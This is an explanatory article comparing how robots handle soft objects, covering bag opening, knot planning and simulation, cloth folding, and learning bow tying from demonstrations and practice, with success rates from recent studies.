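*A gripper for flap separation and opening of sealed bags* (Foix, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) works out the mechanics of the first step, in which a finger or roller drags the top layer across a table. The top layer slides alone if the two layers grip each other less strongly than the finger grips the top layer and the table grips the bottom one. Tables are often too slippery to hold the bottom layer, so both layers move together.

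People get round this by holding the layers down with another finger. The top layer then has to buckle upwards between the two fingers, which takes a force of about

*F* = π²*Ewh*³ / 12*l*²,

where *E* is the stiffness of the material, *w* and *h* are the layer's width and thickness, and *l* is the distance from the holding finger. The drag has to exceed this force for the top layer while staying below it for the bottom one. Because thickness enters as a cube, a film a quarter as thick as a sheet of paper buckles at one sixty-fourth of the force, even if the material is equally stiff. The bottom layer buckles just as easily, so a finger that presses slightly too hard picks up both.

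People also rub the two layers between finger and thumb until they slide apart. Holson describes this motion as the tricky part of using a dog-waste bag. According to Foix and colleagues, most robot grippers, including those on most humanoids, can't do it.

### Research on bag opening

*AutoBag* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) avoided separating the layers by turning the bag upright and opening it from above. A two-armed robot with parallel grippers and an overhead camera had to open a crumpled shopping bag, put two small spray bottles inside and lift the bag.

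The researchers first trained a network to find the bag's rim and handles. They marked these parts with paint that glows only under ultraviolet light, photographed each position under ordinary and ultraviolet light, and used the glow to label the ordinary image automatically. They collected 500 images of each of four bags. In the tests, which used unpainted bags, the robot shook the bag to spread it out, pressed it against the table to flatten the base and let air in, and flipped it over. It then put both grippers into the mouth and moved them apart, repeating this step until the opening was large and round enough according to the network.

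The robot lifted the bag with at least one bottle inside in 16 of 30 attempts, and with both in 9. It got at least one bottle into the bag in 8 of 12 attempts when the bag started upright and slightly open, but in only 1 of 6 with the most crumpled bags. In 38 per cent of failures, it used up its 15 permitted actions.

Keeping the bag's mouth open was a separate problem. When the researchers tried the simpler method of having the robot hold the bag by its handles, the mouth usually closed as soon as one gripper let go to fetch a bottle. An earlier project used three robot arms, two to hold the bag and one to inflate it with a leaf blower.

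*Bagging by Learning to Singulate Layers Using Interactive Perception* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) then introduced SLIP-Bagging, a new method that flattened the bag and lifted only the top layer to make an opening at the side. A one-millimetre difference in the gripper's height could determine whether it caught no layer, one or both, and no single height always worked.

The robot therefore tested each grasp by pinning the bag with one gripper and pulling it gently back and up with the other for about five seconds. A network trained on 800 videos judged from the movement how many layers the pulling gripper held. If the gripper had missed, the robot tried again one millimetre lower, and if it had caught both layers, three millimetres higher. This worked in 40 of the 45 attempts in which the robot had managed to flatten the bag first. A version that relied only on the depth camera caught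 a single layer in 5 of 48 attempts, even though those bags started flat.

SLIP-Bagging got all six rubber ducks into the bag and lifted them in 32 of 48 attempts, including 16 of 24 with bags it hadn't seen in training. On thin plastic bags it succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for AutoBag. AutoBag scored lower than it had in 2022 partly because this test was stricter and required all six ducks to stay in the bag. Both studies excluded bags whose sides stuck together tightly, as they do in new bags.

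In a 2026 paper, Foix and colleagues described a gripper designed for that first separation. A toothed silicone roller drags the top layer while two flexible fingers hold the bag down. They made it for sterile hospital pouches, and a nurse may open as many as 240 of them in a shift. With the layers clamped, it separated every material they tried, including paper, fabric and plastic, though plastic aprons worked only within a very narrow range of pressing force. In a 60-attempt test, two of these grippers pulled pouches open with what the researchers called a very high success rate. The most common failure was torn paper.

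*SimWeaver* (2026) reports the highest recent success rate among learned methods that use ordinary plastic bags. After training on 200 simulated demonstrations, a two-armed robot put a snack into a plastic bag and lifted it in 20 of 23 attempts (87 per cent). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 95 per cent. The stated task begins with putting the snack in, so the robot may not have had to separate the sides of a flat bag.

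Robots succeed much less often when they have to stretch a bag's mouth over something. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a robot fitted a bag into a bin and secured it round the rim in 8 of 20 attempts (40 per cent), although the same model succeeded in 97 of 100 attempts at picking up and placing objects. Two competing models succeeded in 7 and 3 of 20 attempts at the bin task. DeepMind's July result for a ziplock bag was also 40 per cent, according to Humanoid.guide.

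Even closed bags can be hard for a robot to tell apart. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot emptying a bin of 30 transparent bags into boxes. In 23 per cent of its failed attempts, the robot picked up several bags at once because it couldn't detect the boundaries between them.

In 2022, a robot with simple grippers could already widen the mouth of a slightly open plastic bag more than half the time. DeepMind's demonstration would therefore be a much bigger advance if its bag started out new and flat.

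### The tasks compared

| Task | What deforms | What the robot must sense | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying a bow | The ribbon, along its whole length | Which strand lies on top, how tight each strand is, and where the hidden parts are | A tight reef bow with even loops |
| Pipetting | Almost nothing, since the tip contains the liquid | The plunger's two stops, and the depth and angle of the tip | An average volume and spread within the ISO limits over ten deliveries |
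| Serving pastry with tongs | The pastry, which may break | Force at the tips, slipping, and any turning of the tongs in the hand | A whole pastry in the right place |
| Spreading or peeling food | The food, permanently | Force through the tool, and which parts remain to be done | An even spread on untorn bread, or a peeled fruit without damage |
| Opening a bag | The whole bag | The position of the rim, the number of layers held, and whether the mouth is still open | A mouth that stays open long enough to put something in |

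## The view that robots need better models of soft materials

If a robot could predict how a ribbon will move, it could try out a movement in software before making it with its hands. People who hold this view want robots to have a model of the ribbon, meaning a function *f* that takes the ribbon's current shape *x* and a hand movement *a* and returns the next shape, *f*(*x*, *a*). To plan three movements ahead, the robot searches for the *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ that bring

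*f*(*f*(*f*(*x*, *a*₁), *a*₂), *a*₃)

closest to the shape it wants. It makes the first movement, looks at the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Such a model would help where bow tying tends to go wrong, because the robot could use it to estimate where the ribbon has gone while the fingers cover the knot. If a fold fails to come through the hole, the visible part of the ribbon will differ from the prediction, so the robot could notice the failure before pulling the knot tight. Switching to a new ribbon should also take less work, because the robot would need new values for width, stiffness and friction instead of a new set of demonstrations.

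There is some evidence that a robot can learn more from the same demonstrations when it has a model of the material. *Learning Sim-Grounded Policies for Bimanual Rope Manipulation from Human Teleoperation Data* (2026) compared two policies trained on the same recordings of people handling rope through a two-armed robot. One policy received images from cameras on the robot's wrists. The other received the rope's three-dimensional shape, which a simulator kept up to date after an initial observation. On a rope arrangement that was new to both, the policy with the simulator had 30.8 per cent less error in predicting the first grasp and pull. This error measures how closely the prediction matched a person's movement, so a low error does not guarantee that the robot will keep hold of the rope.

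### Planning a knot as a list of crossings

Robots were already handling rope in the 1980s. Inaba and Inoue (1985), in *Hand Eye Coordination in Rope Handling*, described a robot that used cameras to check its grasp and guide the rope. They considered visual feedback and three-dimensional checking key to handling flexible objects. By the mid-2000s, researchers also had a way to plan how a robot would tie a knot.

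Their method ignores most of the numbers that describe a rope's shape and keeps only its crossings. If you follow a rope on a table from one end to the other, you meet every crossing twice, once on the upper strand and once on the lower. If you number the crossings and write O for "over" or U for "under" at each meeting, the resulting list describes the knot however the rope curves. Takamatsu and colleagues published a notation of this kind, P-data, in 2006. *TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) describes P-data as a record of which segments cross, which one is on top, and a plus or minus sign for the direction of each crossing.

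A robot needs only a few kinds of move to change the list of crossings in a rope. Three come from knot theory and are named after Kurt Reidemeister. R1 makes a loop and adds one crossing. R2 slides one stretch of rope over another and adds two. R3 slides a strand past an existing crossing and leaves the number unchanged. These three moves can't turn an unknotted rope into a knotted one, so robot planners also use a move called Cross, which passes a free end over or under another part of the rope.

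An overhand knot, the simplest knot, takes three moves:

| Move | Crossings met along the rope |
|---|---|
| Start with a straight rope | None |
| R1: lay the free end over the rope to make a loop | 1U 1O |
| Cross: pass the end under one side of the loop, so that it comes up inside | 1U 2O 1O 2U |
| Cross: bring the end out over the other side | 1U 2O 3U 1O 2U 3O |

In the finished knot, over and under crossings alternate. The same outline with three crossings allows eight combinations of over and under, but only the left-handed and right-handed overhand knots alternate. The other six come undone when someone pulls the ends.

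A computer can find the moves itself by searching. It starts from the empty list, writes down every list it can reach in one move, then every list it can reach from those, and so on until it reaches the target. More than one sequence of moves may work. *KnotDLO* (2025) describes a robot planner that reaches an overhand knot through the moves R1, R2 and Cross, without any recorded robot demonstrations.

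The number of states in the map grows quickly with the number of crossings. Freund and colleagues count one state with no crossings, four with one, dozens with two and hundreds with three. A reef knot has six crossings. A bow drawn flat has about 15, because its second half knot is tied with folded ribbon, so each of that half knot's three crossings becomes four.

The robot still has to turn each move into a grasp and a pull. Wakamatsu, Arai and Hirai (2006) worked out where to hold the rope and which way to move it for each change in the list, and added a method for tightening the finished knot. They concluded that, in theory, a single hand that can move in three directions and rotate about one axis could tie any knot in a rope on a table. Wakamatsu, Tsumaya and Arai (2005) reported that an earlier version of the system tied an overhand knot in an experiment. The table helps a lot by keeping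 the rope in place whenever the hand lets go. A ribbon pulled tight round a gift box would start to slip when the hand released it.

Later planners added physics simulation. In *Learning Topological Motion Primitives for Knot Planning* (2020), the computer first searches for a list of moves, then simulates how the rope will respond to each one. The robot follows the simulation, using a camera to compare the real rope with the simulated one and adjusting its movements when they differ.

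Freund and colleagues built on TWISTED, a planner that had learned from a large set of random rope movements to make each change in the rope's crossings with a single movement. They replaced these single movements with policies trained by trial and error. A policy gained a point for producing the intended change in the crossings, lost one for any other change, and could nudge the rope several times before changing the crossings. With up to 30 minutes per knot, the best version succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts on a varied set of three-crossing states and 26 per cent on a set of four-crossing states. The previous system had managed 0 and 10 per cent on the same sets. Training and testing both took place in simulation, with a hand that was not attached to an arm and software that had access to the rope's exact shape.

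Twenty years after the first planners, choosing the moves for a simple knot is easy, but carrying them out is still unreliable, even in a simulator that gives the robot complete information. The list of crossings also leaves out much of what a robot has to control when tying a ribbon, including tension, loop size and whether the shiny or dull side is showing.

### Simulating the ribbon itself

A robot needs a simulation of forces to predict whether a push will move a fold through a hole or just buckle it. *Discrete Elastic Rods* (Bergou, Wardetzky and colleagues, 2008) introduced a widely used method for quickly computing how a thin rod bends and twists.

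Their program represents the rod as a row of points joined by straight segments. Each segment also has one angle, which measures how far the material has rotated about the rod's centreline. Bending depends on the angle φ between neighbouring segments, through the quantity

κ = 2 tan(φ/2),

and twisting depends on how much the rotation changes from one segment to the next. From these, the program calculates the elastic energy and the force on each point. It moves the points a tiny step forward in time, restores the segments to their proper length, checks for collisions and repeats. Twist travels along a rod much faster than bending does, so the program saves time by letting the twist settle fully at every step.

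The method handles rods that bend more easily in one direction than another, as ribbon does. Bergou and colleagues checked it against cases with known mathematical solutions, such as a twisted rod that buckles into a spiral, and the errors shrank as they used more points. They also tied a loose overhand knot in a silicone wire and twisted its ends, and the real and simulated knots jumped to similar new shapes. Each step of the 60-point knot simulation took about 0.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor of the time.

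That knot was loose, and tight knots depend on the physics that the method covered least. Bergou and colleagues used other researchers' software to handle collisions and left open how friction at a contact should twist the rod. The method's curvature term, κ, also grows without limit as two segments fold flat against each other, whereas a real ribbon creases and stays creased.

Contact is still awkward to simulate. Many programs treat it as a stiff spring that pushes the rod away from a surface when it gets too close. *DeformX* (Yang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to simulate rope and cable. Its rod calculations need time steps of about a hundred-thousandth of a second, while the robot simulator connected to it advances by about a hundredth, so the rod program takes roughly a thousand steps for each step of the robot simulator.

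Even a perfect program would need accurate measurements of the particular ribbon. Its bending stiffness over the flat face grows with the cube of its thickness, so overestimating the thickness by 10 per cent makes the calculated stiffness 33 per cent too high. Friction is harder to measure, and because its effect multiplies with every turn, a small error can change which layer of a knot the program predicts will slip.

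*DLO-Lab* (2026) reports that a rope simulated with default values moved visibly differently from the real one, especially when the robot lifted it and bent it sharply. After software adjusted the values to fit video of the real rope, the two stayed close together. *Point It, Strike It* (2026) describes a robot that swings a rope at a target and can estimate a new rope's properties from a few practice swings. A robot could similarly flex a ribbon before tying it, although gentle flexing would reveal more about the ribbon's stiffness than about its friction against itself in a knot.

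### How accurate does the model have to be?

The best recent result for rope and cable used a very crude model. In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to run a cable through one, two or three U-shaped clips. They simulated the cable as a chain of stiff links with springs at the joints. The springs' resting positions drifted as the cable bent, to imitate a cable that keeps its bends. The researchers acknowledged that these settings did not match the usual measurements of a material. But the model ran fast enough for the robot to practise in thousands of simulations at once, without human demonstrations.

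On the real robot, it got the cable through one clip in 24 of 24 attempts, through two in 22 and through three in 18. An earlier system that had learned from human demonstrations managed 19, 14 and 12 out of 24. The new system took 87 seconds for three clips, compared with about 200 for the earlier one. It did equally well on three clips with nylon rope, an Ethernet cable and a charger cable, but dropped to 14 of 24 with a thicker HDMI cable.

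Tao and colleagues pointed out that the comparison favours the new system in one respect, because its software received the exact position of every clip. The older system, however, was better equipped to replan and recover. They also took the older system's results from the earlier paper and estimated its time from videos. With 24 attempts each, the difference on three clips could partly be luck.

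Other tests by Tao and colleagues suggest that the shape of the cable wasn't the main obstacle. After careful tuning, the simulated arm's joints still differed from the real arm's by half a degree on average, which can move the gripper by about six millimetres at a reach of 70 centimetres. The real arm succeeded in at most 10 of 20 attempts at a difficult single clip when the researchers sent it the policy's commands directly, but in 15 when they ran each command on a simulated arm first and had the real arm copy the result. Varying the cable's starting position in training also helped, raising the robot's successes from 5 of 20 attempts with no variation to 15 with the most.

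Yang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that modelling rope as a chain of rigid links oversimplifies how it bends and twists, and that engineers have to tune such models by hand. Their simulator uses measurable properties such as the material's stiffness. A robot trained entirely in this simulator to swing a rope missed its real targets by an average of 6.6 centimetres.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A robot can't correct a swing halfway through, so its prediction has to be right from the start. Cable routing is slow enough that the robot can watch the few centimetres of cable behind its gripper and react when they bend the wrong way. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) describes a similar split in bending wire, a USB cable and cotton rope into set shapes. A policy trained in simulation made the large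 movements, and the robot needed camera feedback for the last, precise ones.

Bow tying is slow, like cable routing, but the fingers hide the ribbon during the steps that most need correction. A crude model may therefore be good enough for laying one end over the other but not for pushing the second loop through. This is a guess, because none of these rope and cable experiments involved tying a bow in flat ribbon.

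### Towels and clothes

Cloth has a longer record of practical results. In 2010, a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, picked up towels from a pile, found two neighbouring corners of each towel and folded it neatly. The towels differed in size, colour and material, and the robot had not seen them before. Folding was fairly routine once the robot had determined how it was holding the towel.

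Most of the effort went into finding the towel's corners. The robot mapped the towel's surface by comparing images from two cameras, and each comparison took two or three seconds. It had to look from many angles, so it needed about five minutes to find one corner and then had to start again for the other, according to Pieter Abbeel, who led the work, in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011). The robot therefore took about ten minutes per towel before making the first fold.

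Abbeel's group then gave the robot a simple model of how cloth hangs. The robot started with a list of possibilities, one for each combination of garment type and grip point. It lifted the garment, noted the lowest point when one gripper held it and the outline when two did, and eliminated the possibilities that didn't match the model's predictions. It then gripped the garment somewhere else and repeated this until one possibility remained. A rough model was enough, and its predictions let the robot skip the slow mapping of the whole surface.

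By 2026, researchers were using cloth models mainly to generate training data for learned policies. In *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), a robot learned entirely in simulation to unfold crumpled clothes by rotating them with one arm. On eight real garments it had never handled, it scored 0.712 for how fully it spread the cloth on the first try, only 3.3 percentage points below its score on unfamiliar garments in simulation. The plastic-bag robot in *SimWeaver* also learned from simulated demonstrations.

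Simulated practice can improve on the human examples it starts from. *ClothDojo* (2026) trained a policy on human demonstrations and corrections, ran it on hundreds of simulated garments, and kept nearly 8,000 of its successful attempts at flattening and folding. Policies that learned from those attempts did better than policies that learned directly from people. Every type of policy tested still had trouble with garments outside the training set.

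Other teams traced the problem to the simulated cloth. *Instant-Fold* (2026) reports that some real garments had stiff edges that stuck out instead of drooping as they did in simulation, and that some garments slid across a slippery table. *FoldNet++* (2026) describes a noticeable gap between reality and the simulators that earlier projects used, especially when clothes crumple heavily.

In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinner in the LeHome Challenge, a clothes-folding contest, describes trying to move a policy from simulation to a real robot. The contestant had spent about three months training the policy and had little more than a week to move it. It didn't work without further training. Cameras, motors and cloth all behaved differently than in simulation, and the contestant suspected that the policy had learned quirks of the simulator. The contestant had also wrongly assumed for months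 that the clothes were for adults.

### Goldberg's case for engineering

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, defends models for a different reason. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), he argued that we can't wait until robots have enough data to learn everything from examples. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of was about one year long.

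Goldberg considered four ways to close the gap. Teleoperation is slow, because a person has to guide every movement. Online video is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, he wrote, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, since an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. He preferred the fourth option, collecting data from robots that already do useful work.

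To be useful, those robots have to be reliable now. Goldberg proposes making them reliable through what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which separate modules use known geometry and physics for jobs such as planning an arm's path. Engineers can test or replace each module on its own. Learned modules handle the remaining jobs, and improve with data the robots record as they work. His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and collected 22 years' worth of robot data. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour.

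Goldberg's argument only partly supports the view that robots need better models of soft materials. He wants models inside the robot's control system, but he distrusts simulations of contact and friction, which much of the research on rope and cloth depends on. The modules he lists deal mostly with the robot's own movements and noisy measurements. Nobody can yet specify a ribbon's friction as confidently as the geometry of a robot arm, which a company can program exactly.

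Goldberg's 100,000-year figure is also better as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, because it assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that people never collect it faster. If people recorded one year's worth in the first year and doubled the amount each year after, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. Goldberg expects learning without explicit models to win in the end, but he disagrees with its supporters about what robots should do until then. The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA among those who expect a much shorter wait.

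### Chosen ropes and tidy scenes

Critics object that model-based robots have mostly worked on ropes and scenes that suited them. Rope on a plain table is easy to see and stays where the robot leaves it. Tao and colleagues gave their robot the position of every clip, and Freund and colleagues gave theirs the position of every part of the rope. In a kitchen, someone would have to measure the ribbon, describe the box and keep other objects out of the way. Each new material might need more modelling, which would cancel much of the benefit of needing fewer demonstrations.

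Supporters now reply that a robot can learn the model instead of having an engineer write it. A video-prediction model takes the current camera image and a proposed movement and generates the images that should follow. It serves as *f*, but works with pictures instead of points and angles, so nobody has to measure stiffness or friction first. *ClothCast* (2026) applies this idea to cloth that is partly out of view. In *DreamPlan* (2026), a planner for soft objects was trained entirely inside a video-prediction model and did much better than planners without such training, though that is a fairly weak comparison. Google DeepMind also used virtual practice spaces for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

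Learning a model from data answers the complaint about hand-built models, but it weakens the original argument that a model lets robots learn from fewer examples, because the model itself must be trained on recordings of soft objects in motion. *Deform360* (2026) is a large collection of such recordings, with touch as well as video, made for this purpose. Robots would need fewer examples overall only if many tasks can share one model. Knots are a hard test for a learned model because a generated video can look right in almost every pixel and still show one strand passing over another when it should pass under. That one mistake can turn a reef bow into a granny bow.

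## The view that robots need more demonstrations and practice

A robot that has learned which movement to make next doesn't need to predict what a ribbon will do. People tie their shoes this way, and few could describe the steps or estimate the friction of the lace. Supporters of this view expect a policy to learn the same skill from enough examples.

The best evidence for this view is *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson and colleagues, 2024), in which a Google DeepMind robot with two simple grippers learned to tie a shoelace in a bow. The robot used four cameras, readings from its own joints, and a network trained on thousands of recordings of people operating the same kind of robot to tie bows. It had no model of the lace and no force sensors.

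### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce movements recorded from people. On ALOHA 2, the inexpensive two-armed robot in the shoelace project, a person moves two small arms by hand while two larger arms copy the angle of every joint. As the person ties the bow, a computer stores the camera images and the movements.

Software then cuts each recording into many training examples. Each example pairs what the robot saw at one moment with the short series of movements that followed, which roboticists call an action chunk. Zhao and colleagues used one-second chunks, each with 50 sets of commands. A set has 14 numbers, one for each of the six joints in each arm and one for how wide each gripper opens. The network therefore has to produce 700 numbers from a single view of the lace.

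Training adjusts the network until its output is close to what the person did. When the robot works alone, it carries out all 50 sets of commands before it checks the cameras again. Planning a whole second at once makes the motion smoother, but the robot can't react if the lace slips during that second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that this might be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. According to Google DeepMind, the first Gemini Robotics model, released in 2025, needed about a quarter of a second to turn camera images into new commands.

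Copying also has a more basic weakness, which is that small errors can build up. After a small error, the lace is in a position that never appeared in the recordings, so the policy's next movement is usually a little worse than a practised one and takes the lace further from familiar positions. Over a task as long as tying a bow, this can continue until the lace is tangled and the robot's movements no longer help. The usual remedy is to include recordings in which people make mistakes and correct them.

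### Why averaging people's movements fails

People tie bows in different ways. Suppose half the operators carry the lace round the left side of the loop, three centimetres from its centre, and the other half carry it round the right. Either route can make a good bow if it matches the first crossing.

In the simplest kind of training, the network gives one answer and is penalised by the square of its distance from the recorded movement. The answer with the lowest total penalty is the average of −3 and +3, which is zero, so the gripper drives straight into the loop, a movement nobody ever made. Penalising the plain distance doesn't fix the problem, because every position from −3 to +3 then has the same total penalty, and training doesn't favour the two routes that work.

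A diffusion policy gets round this by producing one plausible movement instead of a compromise between all of them. In a simplified form, training takes a recorded movement *A* and adds random noise to it:

*x* = *A* + σε,

where ε is a random number and σ sets the strength of the noise. The network receives *x*, the camera images and the noise level, and learns to estimate the noise. When the robot works, software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until a usable movement is left. Zhao and colleagues' robot did this in 50 rounds, which took 0.043 seconds altogether on one graphics card.

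The shoelace example shows why the result isn't another average. With equal numbers of people going left and right, the best estimate of the original movement is

3 tanh(3*x*/σ²) centimetres.

If a noisy movement is one centimetre to the right and the noise is strong, say σ = 6 centimetres, the estimate is only a quarter of a centimetre to the right, close to the useless middle. Once the noise shrinks to one centimetre, the estimate for the same position is almost three centimetres to the right. Over the rounds, the movement settles on the right-hand route, though a different random start would have settled on the left.

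Physical Intelligence uses flow-based policies, which are similar to diffusion policies. The network learns which direction leads from random noise to a recorded movement. To generate a new movement, it starts from random noise and follows those directions, usually in fewer steps than diffusion takes.

When Zhao and colleagues had the robot put crumpled shirts on a hanger, the diffusion policy succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, while a carefully tuned network of similar size that learned by minimising plain distance succeeded in 25 per cent. They didn't repeat this comparison with laces. In one simulated task with only 201 demonstrations, the simpler method beat a diffusion policy with the same small set-up by 58 per cent to 48. Diffusion therefore seems to help mainly when there are many recordings by people with different habits.

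A robot using diffusion can still tie a bow wrong, because it chooses its route again every second. Zhao and colleagues' network used only the latest images, so if the grippers hid the first crossing, it could start in one person's style and continue in another's, which might produce a granny bow. Having every operator tie the same way reduces that risk. The operators who recorded the shoelace task had written instructions, and some also had a short lesson in the best technique.

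### 5,133 recorded bows

Zhao and colleagues collected more than 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks over eight months, using ten robots in two buildings. The 35 operators weren't researchers and worked without researchers watching. They recorded 5,133 demonstrations of shoelace tying, 2,212 from neat starting positions and 2,921 from messy ones.

In the neat version, the shoe began in the middle of the table with its laces stretched outwards. In the messy version, it could point up to 45 degrees to either side, and the laces didn't have to be flat. The robot had 80 seconds to centre the shoe, straighten the laces and tie the bow, with no partial credit. It succeeded in 14 of 20 neat attempts and 8 of 20 messy ones. With so few attempts, the true success rate for neat laces could plausibly be between about 46 and 88 per cent.

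The researchers believed theirs was the first policy to tie shoelaces by going directly from camera images to movements. The result compares well with knot tying by geometric planning. *KnotDLO* tied an overhand knot, which is much simpler than a bow, in half of its 16 attempts. However, its robot had only one hand and started from new rope arrangements.

Tying a bow is also easier on a shoe than on a gift box, because the eyelets keep the laces from sliding and a lace is easier to pick up from a table than a quarter-millimetre strip of ribbon. Zhao and colleagues reported whether the robot completed a bow, but not whether it was a reef bow or a granny bow.

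The skill took a lot of data and computation to learn. If each recording lasted 40 seconds, the shoelace demonstrations alone contained about 57 hours of tying, not counting the time to reset the shoe. Training then took about 265 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips.

To find out how many recordings a robot needs, the researchers trained smaller networks on random portions of the shirt data. They didn't run this test on laces.

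| Shirt demonstrations | Success with neat shirts | Success with messy shirts |
|---|---|---|
| 8,658 | 75% | 70% |
| 6,493 | 75% | 70% |
| 4,329 | 85% | 20% |
| 2,164 | 30% | 0% |

Half the demonstrations were enough for a shirt that started flat, but not for a crumpled one. This supports the view that soft objects need a lot of data, since they can start in so many shapes. But the last 2,165 demonstrations brought no measurable improvement. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain, though it suggests that adding more demonstrations of the same kind eventually stops helping.

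The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Operators who finished quickly had usually made fewer mistakes, so the researchers took the 2,164 recordings in the smallest set and kept only the faster half. Success with neat shirts rose from 30 to 55 per cent, but fell back to 40 per cent when they kept only the fastest quarter, 541 nearly faultless recordings. They suspected that this cleanest set had too few examples of recovering from a mistake. That explanation is plausible but not established, because the 55 and 40 per cent results differ by only three successes if each test had the usual 20 attempts.

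A few thousand recordings don't have to cover every shape of an object that takes 150 numbers to describe, because a good policy can first bring the object into a familiar shape. Zhao and colleagues' robot learned to straighten the shoe and laces before tying them, as the operators had done. One way of straightening can work from thousands of slightly different starting positions.

Training on demonstrations works only for starting positions that resemble something in the recordings. The robot failed when the shoe tipped over or flipped round, and when the laces tangled. Supporters of the data view would record some tangles and train the robot again. That would probably teach it to handle those tangles, but laces can tangle in many ways, and each kind may need different movements to undo.

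### From one task to thousands

*ALOHA Unleashed* used a separate network for each task, so nothing the robot learned about shirts could help with shoes. The first Gemini Robotics model combined many tasks in one network. Google DeepMind spent 12 months recording thousands of hours of teleoperation on ALOHA 2 robots, covering thousands of tasks. The company also trained the model on web documents, images, video and questions about physical scenes.

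After this broad training, the model succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at half of 20 short tasks. It handled soft objects relatively well, for example when folding a cloth or wrapping a wire round headphones, but inserting a shoelace remained hard.

For longer tasks, DeepMind added specialised training with between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations per task. In one, the robot packed a lunch bag. It slid a slice of bread into a plastic bag and zipped it shut, put grapes in a container and sealed the lid, then put both in the lunch bag with an energy bar and zipped it up. The task took more than two minutes, and the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts.

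Making a paper fox took four precise folds, and the robot succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. A crooked fold is hard to undo because the crease stays in the paper, and each fold leaves more layers for the next one. The specialised model also used metal tongs to move snap peas into a salad, with one arm holding the tongs and the other pressing them shut, and succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts.

DeepMind trained the same kind of Gemini Robotics network on the specialised recordings alone to test how much the broad training had contributed. This version failed every attempt at every task. The company concluded that the broadly trained network had gained a kind of physical common sense from its varied robot data, which it needed for long and delicate work.

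That conclusion fits the lunch bag and the fox better than the tongs. A diffusion policy trained only on the tongs recordings moved the peas in 15 of 20 attempts, four more than the specialised Gemini model. The same method packed only 4 lunch bags out of 20 and folded no foxes. A large network may need a lot of data before it can do anything, while a simpler one can learn a short task from a few thousand examples. Broad experience seems to matter most when the robot has to perform many steps in sequence, as in tying a bow.

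Broad training also reduces the number of new examples a short task needs. DeepMind took eight pieces of the longer tasks, such as zipping the lunch bag and making the first fold of the fox, and gave the model at most 100 demonstrations of each, which took between 15 minutes and an hour to record. The model succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on seven of the eight.

### Sharing skills between robots

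Recordings would be more useful if one robot could use what another had learned, but commands for different robots may not match. An ALOHA 2 robot takes 14 numbers per command, while a single SharpaWave hand has 22 degrees of freedom. Copying joint angles from one to the other would be meaningless, even though both may need to move the end of a ribbon along the same path.

In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. DeepMind first trained it only for ALOHA robots, then trained it further for a pair of Franka arms and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. The Franka arms could fold a dress and fit an industrial belt. DeepMind also tested adapting the model to new tasks with fewer than 100 examples.

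Three months later, Gemini Robotics 1.5 made learning across different robot bodies part of the main model. Google DeepMind (2025), which calls the technique motion transfer, said it helped the model learn new skills faster. According to Parada, by July 2026 a later on-device model that inherited the technique could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

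For ribbon, this could mean that thousands of bows recorded with cheap grippers help a humanoid with much more expensive hands. The steps both robots share, such as laying one end over the other and pulling evenly, should transfer better than those that depend on fingers. A gripper has no movement equivalent to rolling ribbon between finger and thumb, so the humanoid would still need recordings from its own five-fingered hand to learn that.

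Human video is another possible source of examples. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2 for its demonstrated tasks on a mix of human teleoperation, video examples and simulations. Goldberg saw drawbacks in all three methods, but the methods can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, video can show thousands of bows being tied and the order of the steps, while teleoperation supplies the motor commands that video lacks.

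WIRED also reported that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. So robots still have to be taught each difficult task, even if broad training has made the teaching shorter.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Operators are slow at tying a bow when they control a robot to do it, and a policy that only copies them will be about as slow. To do better, the robot has to practise. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task and receives a score, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely.

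A single score at the end of a task gives little guidance about which step went wrong. If a bow falls apart at the last pull, the cause may be a slack half knot tied half a minute earlier, and the other seven steps may have gone well. Physical Intelligence's Recap method, introduced in November 2025, addresses this with a second network called a value function. It estimates from the current scene how much longer the robot will take to finish, with a penalty if the robot is likely to fail.

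Suppose the value function estimates that a half-tied bow needs another 40 seconds. The robot spends two seconds forming a loop, and the estimate falls to 30. The total is now 32 seconds instead of 40, so the movement was eight seconds better than expected. If the robot had spent those two seconds letting the half knot slip, and the estimate had risen to 60, the movement would have been 22 seconds worse than expected. Roboticists call this difference the advantage of a movement. It lets training assign credit or blame to individual movements before the bow is finished.

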